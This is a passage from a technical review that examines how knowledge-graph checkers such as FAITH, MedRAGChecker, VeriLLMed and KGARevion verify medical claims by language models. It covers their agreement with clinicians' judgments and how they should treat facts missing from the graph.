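| 0.001 | 3,400 | 1.11 | 1,000 |
| 0.005 | 17,000 | 1.65 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 34,000 | 2.72 | 100 |

The last column follows from all the PageRank values adding up to 1. At most 1,000 of the 3.4 million concepts can have a penalty factor of 1.11 or more. The middle concept in the second example, with a PageRank of 0.005, is therefore an extreme case. With an average concept in its place, the claim would have scored 0.14 instead of 0.10.

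KL-REL's logarithm separates ordinary concepts much more sharply than FAITH does. Suppose one path runs through a concept with 20 edges and another through a concept with 20,000, with everything else as in the second example. KL-REL would score the second path 63% lower. If PageRank is roughly proportional to the number of edges, FAITH would score it only about 2% lower. FAITH still penalises paths through the very largest hubs. These might include nodes as general as "disease", but probably not a concept such as "cough".

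Without the PageRank term, the score is close to *S* times the harmonic mean of the co-occurrence similarities, divided by the number of edges. A direct edge can therefore score up to 1, a two-edge path up to 0.5 and a three-edge path up to 0.33.

The formula uses the relations along the path and the concepts in the middle, but not the subject or object. Any kind of cough that the graph links to bronchiectasis only through "cough" therefore gets the same score as dry cough. That could include barking cough, which is typical of croup, a childhood infection, but not of bronchiectasis.

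The choice of path can affect a claim's score as much as the formula does. KL-REL considers the possible paths and keeps the highest score, whereas FAITH scores only the shortest path. Zhou and colleagues explain that searching every path in so large a graph is impractical. They also cite Ciampaglia and colleagues to support the idea that the shortest path is the most informative, but in that earlier work "shortest" meant the path through the most specific concepts, even if it had more edges. If UMLS joined a drug and a disease by both a vague direct edge and an informative path of two edges, FAITH would use the vague edge.

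### Can a claim score below zero?

FAITH's scores can range from −1 to 1, and Zhou and colleagues interpret a negative score as a sign that the claim contradicts medical knowledge. But *D* is always positive, so a score is negative only if the average cosine similarity *S* is negative.

Zhou and colleagues introduce *S* with the example of "indication", a condition that a drug is used to treat, and "contraindication", a condition that makes the drug unsafe. They argue that a checker must treat the two relations differently even when each directly links the same two concepts. The formula treats them differently only as far as their embeddings differ, and opposites often have similar embeddings because people use them in similar contexts. "Indication" and "contraindication" also share most of their letters.

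Using *u* does not reliably separate the two relations either. Both join drugs to diseases, so they appear alongside many of the same other relations and are likely to have a high co-occurrence similarity.

Suppose a language model recommends a drug for a disease, but the graph links the two with a direct "contraindication" edge. If the claim's relation and the edge's relation have a cosine similarity of 0.7 and a co-occurrence similarity of 0.9, the claim scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. This dangerous recommendation would outscore every true claim that the graph supports only through a path of two or more edges.

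These similarities are invented, and the real ones depend on the embedding model. The paper's main text doesn't name that model or report how it scores opposed relations. FAITH's scores agree with clinicians' ratings better than rival measures' scores do, but an overall correlation can be high even if the method handles contraindications badly. A developer could avoid the problem by listing opposed relations by hand and treating a match between them as a contradiction, regardless of their embedding similarity.

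Averaging claim scores can hide an error in a long answer. If nine claims score 0.72 and a false one scores 0.10, the answer scores 0.66. A correct answer whose facts are only indirectly connected in the graph might score 0.10, because the average partly reflects how directly the graph records a subject. FAITH keeps the individual scores, so a reader can still find the low-scoring claim. When Zhou and colleagues used FAITH to decide which answers to withhold, they withheld a chosen percentage, starting with the lowest scores, rather than setting a fixed pass mark.

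### Letting a trained model read the triples

A path formula reduces the claim to two concepts and a relation. A trained model can instead use the claim's full wording together with the triples around its concepts. The main comparison of this method with simpler ones comes from outside medicine and uses FactKG, a collection of 108,675 claims, each labeled as supported or refuted. The claims are based on DBpedia, a general knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia.

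In *Fact or Fiction?*, Opsahl (2024) simply collects every triple that contains a concept from the claim. The program adds these triples as text after the claim, and BERT, a small language model from 2018, classifies the whole sequence. This method reached 93.5% accuracy and used less computing power than earlier work, which had trained language models to choose the relevant triples and reached 77.7%.

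Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026), in *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, repeated this method and compared it with programs that use 29 hand-designed features of the graph around each claim. The best of these programs, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees.

| Method | All claims | Claims with a negation |
|---|---|---|
| 29 graph features (XGBoost) | 66.5% | 41.1% |
| Graph neural network (QA-GNN) | 69.6% | 50.6% |
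| BERT reading the claim and triples as text | 92.7% | 91.7% |

A graph neural network, which passes information along the graph's edges, did little better than the hand-made features. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that BERT has an advantage because it can compare each word of the claim with each word of the evidence, and that a graph neural network struggles to represent a missing edge because it relies on existing ones. The feature-based program did worse than chance on negated claims. Its results by type of claim are only a rough guide, because the accuracies for single-step and multi-step claims imply an overall figure of at least 70%.

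The 26-point gap between BERT and the features shows that the general shape of the graph is a poor guide to truth. The features describe the neighbourhood of a claim, with measures such as the number of edges, the number of disconnected pieces and the presence of relations about places or dates. None of them looks up the claim's own triple or scores a path from its subject to its object. The result therefore does not extend to all symbolic scoring, meaning scoring by explicit rules and graph measurements, because the study did not test exact lookup, KL-REL or FAITH.

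The negation result is more relevant to those methods. Ciampaglia and colleagues acknowledged that their formula could not handle negated claims. FAITH could use "does not prevent" as the claim's relation, but that phrase's embedding would probably be close to the embedding of "prevents". A model that reads the full sentence at least has the word "not" in its input.

BERT's success may not carry over to medicine. Upadhyay and colleagues trained it on 86,367 FactKG claims with known verdicts, while the two sets of medical claims on which Zhou and colleagues tested FAITH contain 750 and 300. FAITH needs no such training. FactKG's claims also come from the graph that the checker uses, so the evidence for a true claim should usually be in that graph.

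FactKG labels the claim that the artist Keith Haring had a predecessor "refuted" because DBpedia lists none. BERT was right about 98% of claims of this kind, which concern whether something has a given property at all. A model trained on such claims could learn to treat a missing edge as evidence that a claim is false, which would be dangerous in a medical graph with many gaps.

The amount of text is another limit. BERT can read 512 tokens (words or parts of words), and about half of the FactKG examples were longer, so the program cut off the end. Upadhyay and colleagues measured the effect by training BERT on 9,645 claims with triples selected in different ways. Accuracy was 52.7% when the triples were cut off at the limit and 73.5% with ten triples chosen at random. Choosing the ten by shared words raised it to 77.5%, and having GPT-4.1-mini help choose them raised it to 78.9%. Most of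 the gain came from using few enough triples to fit within the limit, with a smaller part from choosing them better.

A larger language model can read the triples without special training. Upadhyay and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini 300 claims, first alone and then with the surrounding triples and ten worked examples. Its accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.0%, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 71.7% to 84.3%. Both are small models by current standards, so today's best models would probably do better. GPT-4.1-mini showed no gain on claims that required a chain of facts, perhaps because the triples reached only one step from each concept.

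Given the triples, GPT-4.1-mini correctly rejected 94% of the false claims (166 of 177) but accepted only 70% of the true ones (86 of 123). Missing facts are unlikely to explain most of the 37 false rejections, since the claims came from the graph itself. Upadhyay and colleagues found that the model could miss the relevant triple among many others, confuse the direction of a relation, or fail to infer something that the triples only implied.

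GPT-4.1-mini also cited an average of about six triples for each verdict. Readers can check these, much as they can check a path in FAITH. But a cited triple may not support the verdict, and Upadhyay and colleagues left testing this for future work.

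## How closely do graph-based scores match clinicians' judgments?

The best evidence comes from a small study of FAITH, whose scores followed clinicians' ratings of whole answers fairly closely. FAITH did less well at identifying the claim a clinician thought was wrong. Later studies of other graph-based checkers have not established how reliable a single verdict is.

### How the clinicians rated the answers

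Zhou and colleagues recruited 20 clinicians in the UK, each with a medical degree and at least five years of practice. The clinicians read answers to 16 questions from MS-AKT, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. The answers came from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 or the official solutions. Each clinician rated five randomly chosen answers for factuality, relevance, potential harm and overall quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and at least two clinicians rated every answer.

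The clinicians agreed with one another reasonably well (Cohen's kappa of 0.64). They rated the official answers highest on every scale, then GPT-4o's, then Llama 3.1's.

Zhou and colleagues then calculated the Pearson correlation between these ratings and FAITH's scores. This correlation is 1 when two sets of figures rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. It was 0.696 for FAITH, compared with 0.081 for BLEU-4, a word-overlap score.

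BLEU-4 is a weak baseline, so comparisons with KL-REL, which scores paths in the same graph, and FActScore, which relies on a language model, are more informative. FAITH matched clinicians' judgments more closely than either. It also did better than ROUGE-L, BERTScore, TransE, two measures that compare the medical concepts in an answer with those in a reference, and the older path formula that ignores relations. Zhou and colleagues call FAITH's lead over all these measures considerable, but BLEU-4 is the only one they give a figure for in the main text.

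### How much a correlation of 0.70 shows

Squaring the correlation gives 0.48, so FAITH's scores account for about half of the variation in the clinicians' ratings. No automatic score could account for all of it, because the clinicians did not fully agree with each other.

The sample was small. Twenty clinicians each rated five answers, and each answer received at least two ratings. These 100 ratings covered at most 48 different answers, because there were only 16 questions and three sources of answers. For 48 independent answers, the 95% confidence interval around 0.696 runs from about 0.51 to 0.82. That is narrow enough to show that FAITH beats BLEU-4, but too wide to show precisely how closely its scores match clinicians' judgments. The answers were also not fully independent, since up to three dealt with the same question. For comparison, *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good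 and Bad AI Responses* (2025), a study of automatic scoring for patients' questions about their hospital stays, collected 2,800 responses from 28 AI systems.

Mixing three sources of different quality may also have raised the correlation. As an invented example, suppose the clinicians' average ratings were 4.6 for official answers, 4.2 for GPT-4o and 3.6 for Llama 3.1, and that ratings within each source had a standard deviation of 0.5. A program that gave every answer its source's average rating, without checking any facts, would then have a correlation of about 0.63 with the clinicians' ratings.

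In a separate test without clinicians, Zhou and colleagues scored five language models on four sets of medical questions, and the models' average FAITH scores all differed significantly. Their ROUGE-L and BERTScore results were about the same, and FActScore did not separate Llama 3.1 from GPT-4o-mini on the MedQA exam questions. The differences in FAITH scores could reflect accuracy, but they could also partly reflect style, because a model that writes in textbook terms will name more concepts that the graph links directly. Separate correlations for the official answers, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 would help distinguish these explanations, though they would be very imprecise with 16 or fewer answers from each source.

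The models are another reason for caution. All five date from 2024, and current models are far more capable. If most answers are now good, their quality varies less, and a score that separated good answers from poor ones has less to separate. The effect on the correlation can be estimated. If *r* is the old correlation and *u* is the new spread in quality divided by the old spread, the new correlation is

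*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²),

provided that FAITH's scores scatter around the trend as widely as before. If the spread in quality halves, the correlation falls from 0.70 to 0.44. FAITH would be the same checker, but its scores would say much less about which of two answers was better.

### Finding the wrong claim

A clinician who sees a low score will want to know which statement caused it. Zhou and colleagues tested whether FAITH's lowest-scoring claims matched the errors that clinicians found. The clinicians marked the single most incorrect claim in each answer they had rated below 5 for factuality, and the researchers turned these claims into triples by hand to compare them with FAITH's.

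FAITH's precision was 0.65 and its recall 0.59, for an F1 of 0.62. About two-thirds of the claims it singled out were ones the clinicians had marked, and it missed about four in ten of the marked claims. The precision may slightly understate FAITH's performance, because the clinicians marked only one claim per answer and a second real error that FAITH found would have counted as a mistake. The choice of the "most incorrect" claim also depends on a clinician's specialty and sense of what matters, as Zhou and colleagues point out.

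They also report a more favourable figure: in 83.6% of these answers, the marked claim was among the five with the lowest scores. This result is less impressive if the answers contained few claims, and the paper's main text does not give the number per answer. Five claims picked at random would include the marked one 25% of the time in an answer with 20 claims, 50% with ten, and 83% with six, which is about the same as FAITH's figure. MedScore averaged nearly 14 claims per answer, while the extractors in *MedRAGChecker* averaged between three and five.

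The test also covered only answers in which a clinician had found a fault, so it cannot measure how often FAITH gives low scores to claims in fully correct answers. That rate matters more as language models improve and make fewer false claims.

Zhou and colleagues also used FAITH to study GPT-4o's mistakes. They counted the types of graph relation in the claims that FAITH rated most incorrect. Nearly half concerned the signs and features of diseases, and claims about what causes a disease were also common. They conclude that GPT-4o struggles to infer a disease from a patient's signs and tends to overstate causes. This may be true, but a graph that recorded symptoms, such as dry cough in bronchiectasis, less completely than other facts would produce the same pattern. Without a clinician's verdict on each claim, the count cannot distinguish GPT-4o's weaknesses from the graph's.

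### Claims that received no score

FAITH leaves any claim with an unmatched term out of its scores. Zhou and colleagues call this conservative because FAITH then scores only claims for which it has a reliable reference.

Leaving out claims that FAITH cannot match makes the clinical results harder to interpret. Suppose an answer contains nine true claims and one dangerously false claim that FAITH cannot match. Clinicians read all ten and give the answer a low rating, but FAITH averages the scores of the nine true claims and may rate it highly. Frequent cases like this would have lowered the correlation, so the figure of 0.696 suggests that they did not dominate the results. But exam answers use standard medical vocabulary, and FAITH could fail to match more claims in a chatbot's everyday wording.

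The main text does not report how many claims FAITH excluded, but *MedRAGChecker* gives a rough range. It matched 94.2% of the concept pairs in its claims to BioPortal, a large collection of medical vocabularies that includes SNOMED CT, but only 62.7% to a smaller graph built for finding new uses for drugs. UMLS is closer to BioPortal in scope, so FAITH's match rate was probably closer to the higher figure. Even so, readers cannot tell from a score alone whether it covers 60% of an answer or all of it. A checker could easily print the number of excluded claims beside the score.

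### Summaries of trials and claims with known labels

Zhou and colleagues also tested FAITH on FactPICO, a collection of 345 summaries of clinical trials. The language models Alpaca, Llama 2 and GPT-4 had each summarised the same 115 trials, and experts had rated the summaries for factual accuracy. FAITH's scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.61, the highest of the methods compared. This estimate is more precise than the one from the UK clinicians because the sample is much larger. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.67, under the same assumption of independence.

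FAITH also ranked the three models in the same order as the experts did, with Alpaca first, GPT-4 second and Llama 2 last. Alpaca's lead is surprising because GPT-4 was by far the most capable of the three, but the experts rated summaries on whether they matched the trial, and a weaker model can do well on that by staying close to the original text.

The result is also puzzling because a medical graph contains general facts, while a trial summary reports what happened to a particular group of patients. If a summary gives the wrong number of patients who recovered, no edge in UMLS can reveal the mistake. A summary may also add a true medical fact that the trial never examined. The graph would support that fact, but an expert could count it as an error. FAITH may be detecting both accuracy and something that tends to accompany it, such as precise medical wording.

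Two further tests used individual claims that people had already labelled. FAITH gave higher scores to true claims than to false ones in both HealthFC (750 claims) and BEAR-FACT (300 claims). These tests are closer to fact-checking than a correlation over whole answers is. But in the main text, Zhou and colleagues show the results as score distributions and don't report accuracy, precision or recall for any cut-off.

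Even if true and false claims have clearly different score distributions, the scores can still misclassify many individual claims. Suppose there are equal numbers of true and false claims, the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and the averages are one standard deviation apart. The two groups would look clearly different on a chart, but the best cut-off, halfway between the averages, would classify only 69% of the claims correctly. A developer who wants to use FAITH to accept or reject claims would need to know its accuracy at the best cut-off, as well as how often it rejects true claims and accepts false ones.

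In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how clinical experts verify real health claims from social media. The experts had trouble connecting the claims to clinical trials, and many claims were too vague to judge without knowing what the writer meant. Joseph and colleagues conclude that verdicts on such claims are inherently subjective, and that fact-checking should be a conversation with the person asking. When a graph-based score differs from a clinician's label, the score may therefore be wrong, or it may reflect another reasonable reading of a vague claim.

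### Withholding or rewriting low-scoring answers

A score that is often wrong about single claims can still be useful if low-scoring answers contain more errors than average. Zhou and colleagues tested two such uses on GPT-4o's answers to MedQA. They withheld the answers with the lowest FAITH scores, or had GPT-4o answer those questions again with relevant facts retrieved from the graph. They varied the share of answers withheld or redone from 5% to 50%. For comparison, they also selected answers by the model's own uncertainty.

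Both methods improved the share of exam questions answered correctly and the FAITH scores of the justifications. Withholding answers based on FAITH scores helped more than withholding them based on uncertainty.

The improvement in FAITH scores is circular, because removing the lowest-scoring outputs raises the average whether or not the scores are accurate. Retrieval has a similar problem, because the added facts come from the graph that FAITH uses for scoring. A model that repeats those facts will tend to score well even if they are irrelevant to the patient in the question.

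The gain in exam accuracy shows that low scores were more common among wrong answers, as judged by MedQA's answer key, which does not depend on FAITH. But a model can choose the right option for a bad reason, so the gain does not show that the justifications became more accurate.

Withholding low-scoring answers also removes correct ones, a loss that the accuracy of the remaining answers doesn't show. Suppose a model answers 880 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a developer withholds the 200 lowest-scoring answers. If 60 of those are wrong, accuracy rises from 88% to 92.5% among the remaining answers. The checker has caught far more wrong answers than the 24 expected by chance, but 140 correct answers have also been withheld. With a newer model that makes only a few mistakes, nearly all of the withheld answers would be correct.

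Retrieval avoids most of this loss, because the model answers the question again when a correct answer is flagged by mistake. Zhou and colleagues suggest using FAITH to decide when to retrieve facts, which would take less computing than retrieving them for every question. This seems the more sensible use of an imperfect score, since a false alarm only adds computing time unless the retrieved facts lead the model to abandon a correct answer.

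### Adding a graph to a text-based checker

*MedRAGChecker* later compares its scores with human judgments, this time of single claims. Its main checker is a set of language models that estimate the probability that retrieved medical documents support a claim. A graph provides a second check. In the paper's recommended version, the graph affects the score only when the estimated probability is above 0.7 and the graph's own score is below 0.3.

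One example is the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The retrieved documents did not mention Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness linked to aspirin in such children, and the text checker gave the claim a probability of 0.93. The graph-based score was 0.05, which brought the combined score to 0.18, so the combined checker correctly rejected the claim.

Because of the two thresholds, the graph can only lower a claim's score, so it can catch errors the text checker missed but can't restore a true claim that the text checker rejected. It may also cause new false rejections.

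To find out whether the graph helped, two annotators, whom the paper does not describe as clinicians, judged claims from three models' answers to 100 questions. The paper reports that the annotators agreed with the combined checker 69.8% of the time and with the text checker alone 63.4% of the time on claims where adding the graph changed the verdict. These figures cannot both be right as described. When the verdicts differ, an annotator can agree with only one checker, so the two rates cannot total more than 100%, but these total 133%. The sample may have included claims on which the verdicts did not differ, but the reported gain of 6.4 points is weak evidence until someone resolves the discrepancy.

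The breakdown by subject is more plausible, though it comes from the same comparison. When the graph changed the text checker's verdict, the change was correct in 72% of cases about drug side effects and 68% of those about treatments. On general lifestyle claims, the graph made the verdict worse in 23% of cases because it relied on loose connections between broad concepts. Medical vocabularies record drug facts most explicitly, whereas advice about sleep or exercise can rarely be expressed as one labelled edge.

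The study also casts doubt on ratings of whole answers, which are the basis of FAITH's main result. In a pilot, the annotators often disagreed about the overall correctness and completeness of long medical answers, so the *MedRAGChecker* team decided not to rely on such ratings. FAITH's clinicians agreed much better, perhaps because they were rating answers to exam questions, each of which has one correct option. Patients' own questions are less clear-cut, and on questions from a Reddit medical forum, even two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, barely agreed beyond chance about whether the documents supported the claims (kappa of 0.13). FAITH's correlation of 0.696 might not hold for questions like these, however good the graph is.

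### Checking the reasoning behind a diagnosis

*VeriLLMed* (Xiang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to check the steps that lead to a diagnosis. It is a visual tool for developers who want to find recurring faults in a medical language model. The researchers tested it with GPT-5-mini, a newer model than any in the FAITH study, on 530 diagnostic questions from MedQA. GPT-5-mini gives its answer and a chain of concepts that leads from the patient's symptoms to the diagnosis. The tool matches these concepts to iBKH, a graph that combines 18 biomedical sources, mainly using the graph's 19,236 diseases and 1,361 symptoms.

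It then looks for three kinds of error. A relation error is a step between two concepts that no path in the graph connects in the right direction. A branch error is a step from a concept that can lead to the correct diagnosis to one that cannot. A missing error is the omission of a concept that would have supported the correct diagnosis but not the model's wrong one. The system can find the last two only if it has the correct diagnosis in advance, so it can detect them in answers to exam questions but not in a live conversation with a patient.

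The test is more lenient than FAITH's in that a path of any length counts as support. It is stricter in that two matched concepts with no path between them count as an error by definition, whereas FAITH leaves out claims whose terms it can't match. If a model reasons from dry cough to bronchiectasis and the graph has no path from one to the other, the developer sees an error in the model's reasoning, even though a clinician might accept the step.

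Xiang and colleagues report that, in case studies and an expert evaluation, their tool helped developers find clinically implausible reasoning. They designed it over six months with five people who build or study language models, and they chose a graph because such developers often lack the medical training to judge a step themselves. That also makes it hard for them to notice when the graph is wrong, so a developer could spend weeks correcting a model's "error" that a clinician would have immediately recognised as a missing edge in the graph.

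## What should a checker conclude when the graph does not contain a claim?

The checker should usually return "cannot verify". A claim's absence from the graph is good evidence against it only where the graph's records of that type of relation are nearly complete, which is true for few medical relations. The best response also depends on what is missing.

### A missing concept, a missing edge or an indirect path

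The graph may have no concept for one of the claim's terms. This can happen with a drug that regulators approved after the graph's latest release, or with one that the language model made up. The linker finds no match in either case, so the checker cannot tell a new drug from an invented one.

Alternatively, the graph may have both concepts but no edge for the claimed relation. For example, it can contain dry cough and bronchiectasis without recording that one is a symptom of the other. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) discusses missing concepts and missing facts separately because estimating them requires different methods. The survey is about general graphs such as Wikidata, but the causes of gaps it lists apply to medicine too: sources are incomplete, programs that extract facts from text miss some, and curators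 have limited time.

Often the graph has no edge for the claim but connects its two concepts indirectly. For example, a path runs from dry cough to bronchiectasis through the general entry for cough. The version of UMLS that FAITH uses has more than 23 million relationships among 3.4 million concepts, so the average concept is linked by about 14 of them. With that many edges, two well-known concepts will often have some path between them even if nobody has recorded the claimed fact.

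None of these gaps shows that a claim is false. Most graphs record only relationships that hold, because there are too many that don't. For example, no curator could enter every disease that aspirin does not treat.

### Three ways to interpret a gap

A developer therefore has to decide whether the checker should treat a missing claim as false (the closed-world assumption) or as unknown (the open-world assumption).

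*A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) describes a compromise called the local closed-world assumption. If the graph lists at least one object for a given subject and relation, a checker using this assumption treats the list as complete and a claim naming any other object as false. If the graph lists none, the checker treats the claim as unknown.

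To write the three assumptions in symbols, let *T* be the set of triples in the graph and *T*\* the set of all true triples, and suppose that the claim (*s*, *r*, *o*) is not in *T*.

- Closed world: (*s*, *r*, *o*) is not in *T*\*.
- Open world: (*s*, *r*, *o*) may or may not be in *T*\*.
- Local closed world: (*s*, *r*, *o*) is not in *T*\* if *T* contains some other triple (*s*, *r*, *o*′). Otherwise it may or may not be.

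The table applies them to three claims that an imaginary graph lacks.

| Claim | What the graph lists instead | Closed world | Open world | Local closed world | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever is a symptom of malaria | No symptoms of malaria | False | Unknown | Unknown | True |
| Dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis | One symptom, a cough with phlegm | False | Unknown | False | True |
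| A certain painkiller contains aspirin | One ingredient, paracetamol | False | Unknown | False | False |

The closed-world assumption is wrong about both symptoms. It works better for administrative databases. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of a company's records of its employees and orders. A medical equivalent is a hospital's list of current inpatients, since the hospital creates an entry for everyone it admits.

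The open-world assumption avoids these mistakes, and Nickel and colleagues consider it justified because knowledge graphs are so incomplete. Freebase, a large general graph, had no place of birth for 71% of the people in it. But as Razniewski and colleagues point out, a database can never return "no" under this assumption, so a checker that followed it strictly would return "unknown" even for the painkiller.

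The local closed-world assumption leads to the right conclusion about the painkiller but the wrong one about dry cough. Nickel and colleagues call it valid for relations with a single object, such as a person's birthplace, but not for relations with many, such as an actor's films. A disease can likewise have many symptoms. If curators fill in a graph gradually, the assumption also changes every other true symptom of malaria from "unknown" to "false" as soon as they enter the first one.

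### Which medical lists could be complete?

Razniewski and colleagues point out that a complete list makes sense only if the relation is clearly defined, as "sibling" is. "Hobby" lacks a clear definition. Albert Einstein played the violin, but it is unclear whether going for a walk or eating chocolate would also count. Symptoms raise a similar problem, because doctors have not agreed how common a complaint must be among patients with a disease before it counts as a symptom.

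By that standard, some medical relations could have complete lists and others could not.

| Relation | Complete list plausible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Active ingredients of a licensed product | Yes | The manufacturer must declare them |
| Approved uses of a drug in one country | Yes, for a given date | The regulator approves each use |
| Parent categories of a disease in one vocabulary | Yes | The vocabulary's editors define them |
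| Diseases that a drug can treat | No | Doctors also prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, and trials find new ones |
| Symptoms of a disease | No | Unusual cases add more, with no clear cut-off |
| Side effects of a drug | No | Some appear only after many people have taken it |

Even where a complete list is possible, a particular graph may not have it. Curators can mark the lists they know to be complete, and Razniewski and colleagues call this mark a completeness assertion. Curators can also record how many entries a list should have. If the graph records that a tablet has two active ingredients and lists both, the checker can safely reject a claim that the tablet has a third. If the graph lists only one of the two, the checker should abstain when a claim names an unlisted ingredient.

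Programs can also estimate which lists are complete. One that Razniewski and colleagues describe learns from lists that people have checked, and combines weak signals such as whether a list has stopped growing and whether its subject is well known. On two general graphs, its F1 was between 90% and 100% for nine of the ten relations tested, all but a person's spouses. Symptoms and side effects would probably be harder still, because the program needs examples of complete lists to learn from.

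### What it costs to treat gaps as false

Suppose a language model makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false, and the graph contains 60% of the true ones. A checker that follows the closed-world assumption accepts the 570 true claims in the graph and flags the other 380. If it also flags all 50 false claims, 380 of its 430 flags, or 88%, are on true claims.

A more complete graph reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 90% coverage, the checker flags 95 true claims along with the 50 false ones, so 66% of its flags are still wrong.

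Now suppose a better language model makes only 10 false claims in 1,000, while coverage stays at 90%. The checker flags 99 true claims and 10 false ones, so 91% of its flags are wrong. In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are false and *c* is the coverage, the share of flags that fall on true claims is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) + *p*].

| Claims that are false | 60% coverage | 90% coverage | 99% coverage |
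|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62% | 29% | 4% |
| 5% | 88% | 66% | 16% |
| 1% | 98% | 91% | 50% |

The same gaps in the graph therefore produce more false flags for each real error as language models improve. At 90% coverage, a doctor reviewing the flags must read about three for each real error from the older model and about eleven for each from the better model. For at least half the flags to be correct, coverage must be about 75% when one in five claims is false, 95% when one in 20 is false, and 99% when one in 100 is false.

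These figures favor the checker because they assume it flags every false claim. If it flagged only 40 of the 50 false claims in the second example, 70% of its flags would be wrong instead of 66%.

If the graph never contains false claims, a claim's absence from the graph multiplies the odds that it is false by 1/(1 − *c*), which is 2.5 at 60% coverage and 100 at 99%. A claim that had a 5% chance of being false before the search has a 12% chance if it is missing from a graph with 60% coverage, and an 84% chance at 99% coverage. If a graph covers 99% of ingredients but 60% of symptoms, a developer could reasonably have the checker reject ingredient claims that are missing and abstain on symptom claims that are missing. The developer would need to estimate coverage for each relation, since an average for the whole graph would hide the difference.

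### How existing checkers handle gaps

Some researchers adopt the closed-world assumption openly. In *Fact-Checking Generative AI*, Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write 1,000 imitation research abstracts, then compared the links between diseases and genes in them with those in a graph made from real abstracts. Across ten samples, 70% to 86% of ChatGPT's links matched. Hamed and colleagues say the rest could be "noise or novelties", so the figures don't show how many were wrong. A match is also weak support, because it shows only that two terms occur in the same abstract.

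Zhou and colleagues leave out claims with a term they can't match to the graph, but FAITH scores every other claim by the shortest path between its terms, even when the graph lacks the claimed fact. In the invented examples used earlier to explain the formula, a direct edge scored 0.72 and a two-edge path scored 0.10. If the graph had only the two-edge path, a true claim would get the lower score, and a developer who rejected low-scoring claims would probably reject it.

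A different policy appears in KGARevion, which Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KGAREVION*, designed to answer medical questions. It writes its own triples about a question, checks them and bases its answer on the ones it keeps. It works in four steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model, such as Llama 3.1, writes one to three triples for each answer option.
2. **Review.** A specially trained copy of the model labels each triple "True" or "False".
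3. **Revise.** The original model changes the subject or object of each rejected triple, and the trained copy reviews the new version. This can continue for several rounds.
4. **Answer.** The original model answers the question using the triples that passed.

The trained copy of Llama can accept a true triple that PrimeKG lacks if the triple resembles others in the graph. Su and colleagues first used TransE to compute embeddings for PrimeKG. They added a small network that converts these embeddings into a form Llama can read alongside a sentence describing the relation, then trained Llama to judge whether triples were correct.

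During the review, KGARevion uses UMLS codes to match each triple's terms to PrimeKG. If either term has no match, KGARevion treats the triple as a case of incomplete knowledge and keeps it. If both terms match and the trained copy outputs "False", KGARevion treats the triple as factually wrong and removes it.

Su and colleagues tested KGARevion on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the average accuracy with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, counting each set equally.

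| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 alone | 51.9% |
| With triples it wrote, unreviewed | 49.4% |
| With reviewed triples | 52.7% |
| With reviewed triples, revised once | 58.3% |

Unreviewed triples made the answers slightly worse, but reviewing them more than reversed the loss. Most of the improvement came from revising the rejected triples. The whole process improved the stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, by about 2% on average, compared with 7% for Llama 3.1. On AfriMed-QA, a separate set of questions from African health care, the gains were 4.6% and 5.2%.

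These results show that the review helps answer exam questions, but they don't show how often it removes true triples. Three of the seven question sets come from STaRK-Prime, a collection built on PrimeKG, so the graph should contain most of the facts relevant to those sets. Gaps in the graph would probably be more common for patients' own questions.

KGARevion can still reject a true claim when an edge is missing. Suppose PrimeKG has concepts for dry cough and bronchiectasis but no edge between them. Both terms match, so the rule for incomplete knowledge does not apply. If the trained copy outputs "False", KGARevion removes the triple as factually wrong. The revision step may then replace dry cough with another symptom, removing the true claim without any sign that the graph lacked an edge.

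The training may encourage such mistakes. A model needs false examples to learn when to answer "False", but most graphs contain only true triples. Su and colleagues do not describe how they obtained their false examples. A common method, according to Nickel and colleagues, is to replace the subject or object of a true triple and assume that the result is false. If the new triple is true but missing from the graph, the model learns to reject a true claim.

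KGARevion's trained copy also cannot answer "unknown". Adding that option may not be enough, because models can struggle to distinguish unknown triples from false ones. *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption* (Yang, Lin and Zhang, 2022) cites a 2021 study by Cao and colleagues that found this problem in the models of the time.

The policies differ most when a term has no concept.

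| Policy | A term has no concept | Both concepts exist, but only an indirect path joins them |
|---|---|---|
| Strict closed world | Reject | Reject |
| Strict open world | Cannot verify | Cannot verify |
| FAITH | Leave out of the score | Score the path, often low |
| KGARevion | Keep | Keep or remove, as the trained model decides |

The strict closed-world policy works best when the language model has invented a drug, because it rejects any claim with a name that isn't in the graph. FAITH would ignore the claim, and KGARevion would pass it to the answering step as if it were sound. But the strict policy would also reject claims about real drugs that are too new to be in the graph. Showing unmatched names to the reader, who can look them up, would be safer.

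### The price of abstention

Abstaining doesn't reduce the number of claims that someone has to check. In the example with 50 false claims in 1,000 and 90% coverage, the checker flags 145 claims as false under the closed-world assumption and returns "cannot verify" for the same 145 under the open-world assumption. The second response is more accurate, since 95 of those claims are true, but the reader no longer gets a warning that any claim is false.

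The checker can reject a missing claim if the graph has a complete list for the relation the claim is about. Suppose the graph has complete lists for the relations in 200 of the 1,000 claims, and 10 of those 200 are false. The checker can reject those 10 and abstain on the other 135 missing claims. Edges that contradict a claim also help. Besides "contraindication", KGARevion can use the label "phenotype absent", which marks a feature that a disease does not have. For the remaining claims, the checker would need another source, such as the medical literature.

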